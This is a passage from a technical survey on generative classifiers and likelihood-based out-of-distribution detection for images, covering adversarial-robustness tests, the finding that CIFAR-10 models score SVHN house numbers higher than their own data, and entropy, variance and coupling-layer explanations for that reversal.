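Fetaya and colleagues also measured how many perturbed images could both fool the Glow classifier and avoid being flagged by a test for low density. They used two attacks, Carlini–Wagner and the boundary attack, first ignoring the density test and then taking it into account. The table gives the share of images that fooled the classifier and avoided being flagged.

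| Dataset | Attack | Density test ignored | Density test taken into account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67% | 100% |

Testing with only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have suggested that the density test worked on both datasets, but the test failed completely against the boundary attack on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues had found that an attack aimed at both their classifier and their tests could not defeat the two together, but they did not try that attack on photographs.

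To find out why the datasets differ, Fetaya and colleagues looked at blends of two real images from different classes,

x(α) = α · x₁ + (1 − α) · x₀

for 100 values of α between 0 and 1. A blend of a dog and a truck is not a normal photograph, so a good density model should reject at least the ones near the middle. On MNIST, this mostly happened. Of 1,487 paths between two digits, only 0.5% stayed above the density threshold all the way. On CIFAR-10, every blend along all 1,179 paths passed, and on average the blends were slightly *more* likely than the real images at the ends. The threshold was not lenient, since it accepted only 78.6% of real test images.

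They attribute the difference to how much of the variation in an image the label explains. Someone who knows that a picture shows a 1 can predict most of its pixels. The label "cat" gives little information about the pose, position or background, so most of what the model has to learn is unrelated to the label.

To test this, they replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, blurred to different degrees. The digits are as easy to tell apart as before, but the images are much harder to model.

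| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. Poor classification is therefore not the cause. The backgrounds clearly matter, but it is less clear which of their properties is responsible. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so the half-strength strokes in a blend of two digits are unusual in themselves, and adding photographs removes this clue. Blending two photographs also lowers the contrast, which could raise the density whatever the labels are.

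### A joint density inside an ordinary classifier

An ordinary classifier computes a number f(x, y), called a logit, for each label, and turns these numbers into probabilities. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, point out that the same numbers can define a joint density:

p(x, y) = exp(f(x, y)) / Z

p(x) = Σ exp(f(x, y)) / Z

where the sum runs over the labels and Z is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Adding 5 to every logit of an image leaves its label probabilities unchanged but multiplies p(x) by e⁵. Ordinary training ignores this freedom, and Grathwohl and colleagues use it to learn a density. Their joint energy-based model, JEM, trains p(y|x) in the usual way and p(x) by raising the density of real images relative to images sampled from the model. Nobody can compute Z for such a network, but it is the same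 for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

JEM labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of a similar design. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained the densities p(x|y) instead of p(x) and p(y|x), accuracy fell to 30.1%. This suggests that JEM's accuracy depends heavily on training p(y|x) as an ordinary classifier does.

JEM computes both scores with one network, so low density and low label confidence can be compared directly as warnings. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in 100 other classes, and CelebA contains celebrity faces.

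| Warning sign | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Blends of CIFAR-10 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low p(x) | Glow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Low p(x) | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Low label confidence | JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Low label confidence | Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

JEM's density detected out-of-distribution images much better than Glow's, but JEM's label confidence did better still on all four sets. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the 2014 argument, though none of these images were designed to get high confidence. Grathwohl and colleagues also report that joint training improved calibration and resistance to perturbations, neither of which depends on checking whether p(x) is low.

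### Diffusion classifiers

The failures on CIFAR-10 could be due to weak models. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, tested a much stronger one. They gave a diffusion model the label as an extra input and computed log p(x|y) for each of the ten labels with the ODE method. The classifier reached 95.04% accuracy at 3.11 bits per dimension, so it largely avoided the trade-off between classification accuracy and likelihood that Fetaya and colleagues had found.

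The classifier also handled blends correctly. Across 500 pairs of images, it generally assigned the blends a lower density than the two real images. But when Zimmermann and colleagues perturbed 216 test images by up to 8 grey levels, it misclassified all of them. High density on blends therefore cannot be why generative classifiers fail on perturbed photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest instead that distance between pixel values is a meaningful measure for digits but not for photographs, or that a robust model needs a hidden variable with few dimensions, which theirs lacks. They measured only whether the labels were right, so a test for low p(x) might still have caught some of the perturbed images.

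*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different result for the same dataset and perturbation size. Its classifier correctly labelled 75.67% of perturbed images, 4.77 percentage points more than the best network trained on perturbed images. The classifier adds random noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to predict that noise, once for each label. It repeats this at many noise levels and picks the label with the smallest average error. This error stands in for −log p(x|y) because it gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

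Both classifiers compare p(x|y) across labels, so the difference between 0% and 75.67% must come from how they make the comparison. Averaging over many noise levels probably helps, because a perturbation of 8 intensity levels hardly matters once the noise is much larger. Chen and colleagues also prove that an ideal diffusion model of a finite set of examples would choose the label whose examples are closest to the image, by a weighted measure of distance. Schott and colleagues used distance in a similar way, and it worked on MNIST.

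Before comparing labels, the classifier also moves the image towards higher density. Chen and colleagues added this step because a practical diffusion model may estimate the density badly at the original image. They never reject an image for having low density, so their result supports comparing across labels, and perhaps purification, but not a threshold on p(x).

The 75.67% comes from attacks that Chen and colleagues adapted to their own method, and it could fall in later evaluations, as the first figure for DiffPure did. They checked for random gradients, a common problem that misleads the attacker, and found that their classifier's gradients varied very little.

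### Shortcuts and changed conditions

More recent work has mostly tested generative classifiers on ordinary data whose composition changes after training. In CelebA, for example, very few of the men are blond, so a classifier trained to recognize blond hair may rely on whether the person is a woman. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared generative and ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks with shortcuts like this. In the groups or conditions where the shortcuts fail, the generative classifiers did best on all five benchmarks. Their margin over the best alternative ranged from 0.5 percentage points on CelebA to 46.5 on a dataset of birds whose backgrounds usually match their type.

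They also ran the cleanest available test of where the gain comes from, training the same text model in three ways on toxic and non-toxic online comments.

| Training objective | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p(y given x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y given x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x given y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning p(x) as well made practically no difference, while learning p(x|y) raised accuracy in the worst group by 26 points and lowered overall accuracy by 12. Both objectives describe the joint distribution, apart from the constant p(y), but they differ in whether the model has to use the label to predict the text. Li, Kumar and Pathak explain that an ordinary classifier stops learning from an example once a shortcut gives the right answer, whereas a model of p(x|y) can always improve its prediction of the rest of the input. In simulated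 data, they also found that the ordinary classifier does better under some conditions, such as when the feature that really determines the label is very noisy.

Not every kind of generative classifier has this advantage. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, used a visual autoregressive model, which turns an image into grids of discrete codes and predicts each grid from the coarser ones before it. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 89.32% accuracy, close to the 90.30% of a diffusion classifier that needs 89 times as much computation. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 91.90%.

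The model's likelihoods were surprisingly unstable. Adding a little noise to an image's internal representation changed 69% of the codes, which noticeably changed the likelihood even though the picture looked almost the same. Averaging over ten noisy versions raised the basic model's accuracy from 83.30% to 88.26%. Training the model to raise an image's density under the right label and lower it under a wrong one had a similar effect, which fits Fetaya and colleagues' view that likelihood training makes too little use of labels.

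On photographs and drawings collected under different conditions, the autoregressive classifier had no general advantage over ordinary networks. It classified 34.0% of sketches correctly, compared with 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 50.3% for a ResNet-101. Chen, Inouye and Gao conclude that the diffusion classifier's strength on sketches probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from being generative. But in the experiment with online comments, modelling p(x|y) helped a great deal even though the model was also autoregressive and learned without any noise removal. Their explanation may well be right for sketches, but it cannot account for the resistance to shortcuts.

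## Ordinary images from other sources that score higher than the training data

In Grathwohl and colleagues' comparison, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave an ordinary SVHN photograph of a house number a higher density than a CIFAR-10 photograph of an animal or vehicle in 95% of pairs. Nalisnick and colleagues had reported this reversal in 2018, and it is probably the best-known evidence against using a trained model's density to recognize unfamiliar images.

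### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one small Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. They then used each model to score test images from its training dataset and from a second dataset with the same image size. The second dataset got higher densities, and therefore fewer bits per dimension, which was the opposite of what they expected. The table also includes models trained on the second datasets.

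| Training data | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.262 |

A gap of 1.075 bits per dimension over 3,072 colour values comes to about 3,300 bits per image. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a typical house-number image is therefore about 2^3,300 times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 test photograph. The gap between clothing and digits is 1.125 bits per dimension, or 882 bits per image.

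The images of house numbers also score higher than the photographs the model trained on, so overfitting does not explain their high scores. Their whole histogram is shifted towards higher density, not just a few extreme images. A cut-off that rejected the least likely 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs would accept nearly all the house-number images.

The density ratio, by contrast, would work well here. A Glow model trained on SVHN encodes a house number in about 1,020 fewer bits than the CIFAR-10 model does. The house number's p(x) is high, but its density under its own source is higher still, as with the smooth image in the invented example earlier. However, using the ratio would require knowing in advance that house numbers were coming.

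### Other datasets and other models

The reversal also appeared with larger and more varied training sets. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave SVHN images higher densities than celebrity faces. One trained on ImageNet gave higher densities to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, by a large margin for SVHN and a modest one for the other two. The CIFAR results are less surprising, since ImageNet also contains many animals and vehicles.

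Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the two main comparisons with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder and got the same result with both, which rules out an explanation specific to flows. They studied the flows most closely, separating the log-density into its Gaussian and volume parts. Images of house numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 photographs on the Gaussian part, as one would hope, but so much higher on the volume part that their total was higher.

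The volume term seemed to cause the reversal, so Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every image. Images of house numbers still scored higher than the training data. The volume term therefore produces the reversal in ordinary Glow, but removing its influence does not prevent the reversal.

Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because house numbers scored higher throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting weights left the gap almost unchanged, so the reversal isn't an accident of one training run.

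### The reversal runs in one direction

A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower densities than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gives clothing lower densities than digits. With these training sets, a density threshold can flag the out-of-distribution images.

Two recent papers measured this asymmetry. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained new Glow models. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, used a modern continuous flow with the type of network common in diffusion models. The table gives the AUROC for using low density to detect images from other sources.

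| Training data | Other source | Glow | Continuous flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.072 | 0.105 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.154 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.509 | 0.496 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.985 | 0.999 |

The two designs were developed years apart, but their results never differ by more than 0.04. For models trained on CIFAR-10, low density is no better than guessing at detecting images of faces and far worse than guessing at detecting images of house numbers. For models trained on SVHN, it detects images from other sources almost perfectly.

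Rejecting images with high density instead of low density would catch most house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model, but it would accept nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph under the SVHN model. Choosing between the two rules therefore requires knowing what the outside images will look like.

Bomatter and colleagues also scored CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage. This comparison is useful because the subjects stay the same. Density separated all four kinds of added noise from clean photographs with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC was only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast, so a blurred photograph had a higher density than a clean one in about 80% of pairs. An image can evidently gain density by losing detail. The average AUROC over all 19 kinds of damage was 0.59.

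### Better density models do not reliably fix it

Fitting the training data better does not reliably remove the reversal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares several sizes of RealNVP, an earlier flow than Glow, trained on CelebA faces, and reports that the models with better likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. The training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a much newer type of model, also failed to detect out-of-distribution images.

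The paper's one-dimensional example shows why a good fit is not enough. Normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outside data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact density of the normal data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A Gaussian model with its mean very far to the left fits the normal data badly, but it ranks values by how far to the right they lie, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92, the best possible.

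### Simple images score high within one dataset

House numbers are less detailed than most CIFAR-10 photographs, and digits are less detailed than clothing. The reversal could therefore be one case of a general tendency for models to give simple images high densities. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) looked for this tendency within a single dataset by ranking the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models.

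PixelCNN++ and iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image as a sequence, were evaluated with the usual autoregressive likelihood. Glow was evaluated with the change-of-variables formula, and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels was evaluated with the score.

I-JEPA is a different case because it was never meant to have a density. It learns to predict features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, and its output is a list of features f(x). Lu and colleagues scored it with an extension of the formula for flows:

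log p̂(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + Σ log σᵢ

Here p₀ is a simple reference density for the features, such as a Gaussian. The σᵢ are the non-zero singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how much f stretches small changes to the image in different directions. For an invertible flow, the sum equals the log-determinant and the formula gives an ordinary density. For I-JEPA, the result may not integrate to 1, so it is safer to treat it as a score rather than a density.

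Lu and colleagues compared rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They measured an image's simplicity by how small its JPEG file is and by how little the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels.

| Model | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | Correlation with smoothness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
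| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The models' scores were also correlated with each other, at 0.89 between the diffusion model and PixelCNN++, 0.75 between iGPT and either of them, and 0.46 between I-JEPA and the diffusion model. Glow's ranking showed the same progression from plain backgrounds to busy textures. It followed the volume term almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.9975, compared with 0.588 for the Gaussian term.

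The densities could be correct even though they correlate with simplicity. The true density of photographs could well be higher for a plane against a clear sky than for one particular arrangement of leaves, because the leaves could have been arranged in many other ways. Testing whether the ranking comes from the training data requires changing that data.

### Training on only the complex images

Lu and colleagues therefore used trained models to find the tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest densities. These 5,000 images were mostly complex, and the researchers trained new models on them alone. They also trained models on just one image, which Glow, iGPT and PixelCNN++ had all given the lowest density of any training image.

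The table shows how closely each new model's ranking of the test images matched the ranking from a model of the same design trained on all of CIFAR-10. Where there are two numbers, they come from widely separated points in training.

| Training data | iGPT | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest-density tenth | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| One complex image | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.84 |
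| None | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The results for the lowest-density tenth are hard to reconcile with the idea that p(x) mainly reflects how common an image is in the training data. Lu and colleagues had removed the simple images, yet all three designs still ranked simple test images above complex ones. The single-image result for iGPT is even more striking, because the untrained network had no such ranking and training on one complex image was enough to produce it.

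The other two designs complicate the single-image result. An untrained Glow already ranks test images somewhat by simplicity, so part of the effect comes from its architecture. PixelCNN++ no longer ranked test images by simplicity when it was trained on one image. Lu and colleagues suspect that it learned the colours and textures of that image, since it gave high densities to test images that resembled it superficially. These rankings also compare test images only with one another, so they don't establish that a simple test image would outscore the training image.

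There are further limits to the claim that deep networks in general favour simple data:

- DINOv2, another network that learns features, gave a ranking of CIFAR-10 with almost no relation to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT (correlations of −0.02 to −0.07). Lu and colleagues blame the enlargement of tiny CIFAR-10 images to the size DINOv2 expects. On ImageNet, where its inputs are closer to normal, it agreed with the other models tested at about 0.54 to 0.57.
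- The diffusion model and I-JEPA also received enlarged CIFAR-10 images, so their scores describe somewhat unnatural inputs.
- Simplicity is not the only influence on density, since the choice of colour mattered a lot for Umapathi and colleagues' single-colour images.

I think the evidence for this pattern is strong in likelihood models of small images and weaker in feature networks, whose scores are not true densities. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why it occurs.

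They also found that adding very slight Gaussian noise to the SVHN house-number images pushed their densities under Glow below those of CIFAR-10. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its measurements of the pixels before and after fit a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 grey levels. The noise alone takes about 2.75 bits per dimension to encode, more than the 2.389 that Nalisnick and colleagues' model needed for SVHN images without added noise. Since the noise hardly changes the variance of the pixels, the result also counts against explaining SVHN's higher densities by variance alone.

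### The two halves of SVHN do not match

SVHN appears in most of these comparisons. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that its official training and test images do not seem to come from the same distribution.

Xiao and colleagues compared random sets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets are in the feature space of an image classifier. Two sets from the SVHN training images had an FID of 3.3, but a set from the training images and a set from the test images had an FID of 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both figures were 5.2. After they pooled all the SVHN images and split them again at random, both figures were 3.3.

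The mismatch between SVHN's training and test images barely affects classifiers, which may be why it went unnoticed. But a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder trained on the training images both needed fewer bits per dimension for the test images. Test images normally need slightly more. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the test set covers the same kinds of picture as the training set but includes more of the easy ones.

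This makes some of the numbers above less reliable. Nalisnick and colleagues scored SVHN test images, so 2.389 is probably too low for house numbers in general, and the gap of 3,300 bits per image is probably too large. The nearly perfect results in the opposite direction could also be slightly too good, because when SVHN is the training data, the normal images in the test are the easy ones, which stand out more from CIFAR-10 photographs.

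The mismatch does not explain the reversal. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, compared its likelihood bounds for the *training* images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and got an AUROC of 0.091. This was a harder test for the reversal, because the house numbers came from the more difficult half of SVHN and the model had trained on the photographs. The result for clothing and digits does not involve SVHN, so the mismatch does not affect it.

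### Why the reversal is rare in tables

Density thresholds were first used on measurements from pipelines and antennas. Kim and colleagues tested whether the reversal also occurs in tabular data, where each item is a row of measurements or categories. They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. For each dataset, they trained NICE, a simple early flow that does not change volume, on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies.

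The flow, using only low density, had an average AUROC of 0.8575 over ten runs per dataset, compared with 0.8363 for the best of 13 other anomaly detectors. It scored below 0.6 on five of the 47 datasets and below 0.5 on only one, yeast, where it scored 0.4652. Yeast seems to be hard for other methods too, since eight of the 13 scored below 0.5 there.

Kim and colleagues say density fails on a dataset only when more than a set share of the other detectors beat the flow and every one of these wins exceeds a set margin. An AUROC below 0.5 is not enough by itself. No dataset met this definition with a required share of 8/13 or more and a margin of 0.3 or more. The standard is very demanding, because a single narrow win by another detector means that density does not count as failing. But the conclusion does not depend on this standard, since no detector beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any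 dataset. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, by comparison, density does worse than other methods by more than 0.8.

Their explanation has two parts, the number of features and how strongly the features depend on one another. The first part starts from an identity for the average difference in log-density between normal data P and outside data Q under a model p_θ:

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

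H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a perfect model, the second term on the right is zero, so the outside data score higher on average if P's entropy exceeds Q's by more than KL(Q ‖ P). If the features are independent and each contributes a similar amount, the total difference grows in proportion to the number of features. A difference of 1.075 bits per feature adds up to about 3,300 bits for a CIFAR-10 image but only 11 bits for a table row with ten features. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features.

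To check this, Kim and colleagues reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained flows on those.

| Training data | Other source | 1,024 components | 30 components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

With fewer components, all four results moved towards 0.5. This fits the argument, since extra dimensions should enlarge a difference in either direction. But all three reversals remained at 30 components, and many tables have at least that many columns, so the number of features cannot be the whole explanation. The argument also assumes that P could in principle produce the outside data, which is doubtful for CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

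Kim and colleagues divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary, by its number of features. The ratio was 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, but 0.39 to 0.81 for four tabular datasets they list. Neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other, while the columns of a table tend to measure different things. Kim and colleagues build on earlier work attributing the reversal in flows to strong local correlations between pixels.

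Their results on embeddings, which are lists of features that a neural network computes from an image or text, fit this part less well. The flow detected anomalies with an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 embeddings, but only 0.58 on SVHN embeddings. The CIFAR-10 embeddings have 512 features and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23, a ratio of about 0.04. That is ten times the ratio for CIFAR-10 pixels, but far below the ratios for the listed tables. What the features describe may therefore matter as much as how strongly they depend on each other.

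Kim and colleagues did not test raw genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of strongly related features. Such tables are the most like images, so their own explanation gives the most reason to expect a reversal there.

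## Why low-level detail outweighs content in the density

Kim and colleagues' argument about the number of features starts from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, proposed as an explanation for the reversal. The identity splits the average log-density of a set of images into a part that depends on how badly the model describes the images and a part that depends only on how varied they are.

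### Entropy in the average score

Let p be the model's density and q the density of the source that supplies the images. For any single image,

log p(x) = log q(x) − log( q(x) / p(x) )

Over many images from q, log q(x) averages to minus the entropy H(q), and the log-ratio averages to the KL divergence of q from p. Therefore

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q ‖ p) − H(q)

In terms of compression, H(q) is the average length of the best possible code for these images, and the divergence is the extra length from using a code designed for p instead. A detector needs the extra length, but the density gives only the sum of the two. If the best code is short, the sum can be low even when the extra length is large.

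A Gaussian example shows how large the effect can be. Let p have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, and let q have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares samples from q with samples from p, both evaluated under p.

| Quantity, in nats | Samples of p | Samples of q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence from p | 0 | 977 |
| Entropy, relative to p | 0 | −2,129 |
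| Average log-density under p, relative to p's own samples | 0 | +1,152 |

Samples of q score 1,152 nats higher on average than samples of p, or about 0.54 bits per dimension. The log density log p(x) is a constant minus half the squared length of x. The squared length averages 3,072 for samples of p and 768 for samples of q, and half the difference is 1,152. The model is exact in this example, so better training could not remove the reversal.

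The identity allows a reversal but does not guarantee it. If a model gave every house-number image zero density, the divergence would be infinite and the low entropy of those images would not matter. An explanation must therefore also account for why models trained on images of animals and vehicles fit house numbers so well.

It is also hard to say how much of the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN comes from entropy. The entropy of CIFAR-10 cannot exceed the best model's score, which was 2.35 bits per dimension in the figures listed earlier. The small Glow model scores 3.46. If the 2.35 figure is right, at least 1.1 bits per dimension of Glow's score is divergence from its own training distribution, about as much as the whole gap between the two datasets. This doesn't refute the entropy explanation, since the reversal persists in newer models that fit better, but Glow is far from the perfect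 model the argument assumes. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem wanted to compare entropy and divergence experimentally and noted that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

The identity doesn't apply directly to models that put all their probability on a lower-dimensional surface. In earlier work by Caterini and others, a model of this kind trained on clothing correctly gave digits a lower density than clothing. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conjecture that such models are less sensitive to entropy.

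### Raising the entropy with noise

If house-number images (SVHN) score high because their entropy is low, adding noise to them should undo the reversal. Kim and Yoon (2026) tested this in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, using Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the SVHN images but not to the in-distribution images. As σ rose from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC for detecting SVHN by low density rose steadily, approaching 1 once σ passed about 0.01.

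They also prove a lower bound on the average advantage of normal images over noisy outside ones. In nats, it is

(D/2) · log( exp(2H(q)/D) + 2πeσ² ) − H(p\*) − KL(p\* ‖ p)

where p\* is the true distribution of the training data and D is the number of values. The last two terms add up to the model's average score on normal images, which is easy to measure. For a Glow model at 3.46 bits per dimension, the bound becomes positive by σ = 2.67 grey levels at the latest, because noise of that size has an entropy of 3.46 bits per value by itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.0105. The agreement with the measured 0.01 is closer than one should expect from a bound on averages, and it assumes that Kim and Yoon used that scale and a similar Glow. Even so, it suggests that the amount of unpredictable detail largely decides the ranking.

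Another experiment replaced each image entirely with noise. A separate pretrained network measured how similar the image was to the training images, and less similar images got stronger noise. The flow's density separated the datasets about as well on this noise as on images with noise added. The flow was measuring only the amount of noise, and all the method's information about image content came from the other network.

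### A single image has no entropy

One objection to this argument is that entropy is a property of a source, while a detector has to judge one image at a time. The same picture of a house number could come from a source of house numbers, of street scenes or of photographs in general, and these have different entropies. One can even choose a source that always produces this exact stored image. Its entropy is zero, so the identity attributes the entire score to divergence, which does not explain the score.

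Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem later added a partial answer based on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average. Draw one normal image and one outside image at random. Let μ be the average amount by which the outside image scores higher, and σ² the variance of that difference. If μ is positive, the outside image scores higher with probability at least

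1 − σ² / μ²

In the Gaussian example, μ is 1,152 and σ is about 40, so a sample of q has a higher density under p than a sample of p at least 99.8% of the time.

Chebyshev's inequality gives a much weaker guarantee for real photographs, because their scores vary so much. Under Glow, images of house numbers score higher than CIFAR-10 photographs in about 95% of pairs. If the score differences follow a bell curve, their average is about 1.6 standard deviations above zero, and the inequality guarantees a higher score in only 63% of pairs. It also gives no information about which images score high.

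The entropy account is better applied to a single image through the number of bits the model needs to encode it, −log₂ p(x), which is defined without any choice of source. An image with large plain areas needs few bits under almost any code suited to photographs. The best evidence is Lu and colleagues' rankings within the CIFAR-10 test set, because the images all come from one source and their scores still follow simplicity closely. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same relationship on held-out images for rectified flows, a relative of diffusion models. The account therefore works for single images to the extent that a model's code resembles a general-purpose one. Explaining why a model trained on animals and vehicles should have such a code requires looking at what it learns.

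### Variance and curvature

Nalisnick and colleagues gave the first mathematical account of the reversal. They approximate the log-density near a central image x₀ by a quadratic function and average it over two datasets. If both datasets have mean x₀, the constant and linear terms cancel, which leaves

E_q[log p] − E_p\*[log p] ≈ ½ · Tr( M (Σ_q − Σ_p\*) )

Here Σ_q and Σ_p\* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and M is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, which describes how sharply log p curves downward away from the centre. If log p curves downward in every direction, a dataset that varies less around the centre scores higher. The formula is exact for the two Gaussians above because log p is quadratic. The curvature is −1 and the variances differ by −0.75 in each of 3,072 dimensions, which again gives 1,152 nats.

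They applied the formula to the version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. The predicted advantage of SVHN over CIFAR-10 is then

(1 / 2s²) · Σ α_c² · ( V_c(CIFAR-10) − V_c(SVHN) )

The sum runs over the three colour channels. V_c is the variance of channel c summed over all pixel positions, s² is the variance of the flow's Gaussian, and α_c depends on the model's weights.

| Colour channel | V_c, CIFAR-10 | V_c, SVHN | Difference |
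| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

All three differences are positive, and squares are never negative, so the formula predicts a reversal whatever the weights are. This fits the finding that neither early stopping nor averaging several models helped. The formula also correctly predicts that a model trained on ImageNet, which has the highest variance of the datasets compared, gives higher densities to SVHN and both CIFAR datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

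Reducing the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving every pixel value towards the middle grey of 128 raised the densities of both sets, as the variance account predicts. But the result supports the entropy account equally well, because halving the contrast of a set of images also lowers its entropy by one bit per value (ignoring rounding).

The formula rests on rough approximations. The average images of the two datasets differ by up to nearly 38 grey levels at some positions. The derivation also ignores correlations between pixels and how each layer's shift depends on the other pixels. Rearranging the pixels of every photograph with the same fixed shuffle leaves the total variances unchanged, so the formula predicts almost no change in density. But shuffled photographs look like static, and a model that assigns high density to smooth images should assign them a far lower one. The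 same problem arose in practice when slight noise reversed Lu and colleagues' ranking of SVHN and CIFAR-10 while hardly altering the variance. Variance probably contributes to the reversal, but a good explanation has to include how pixels relate to their neighbours.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied that relationship in flows built from coupling layers, the rescale-and-shift steps of Glow and RealNVP. If the layer's network outputs a shift t and a log-scale s for a value x, the layer turns x into

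y = (x + t) · exp(s)

Each s adds directly to the log-density through the volume term, so training favours large values. But a large s also magnifies x + t, which pushes the output away from the centre of the Gaussian, where the density is lower. A large s therefore raises the log-density overall only if x + t is close to zero, which means −t must predict x accurately.

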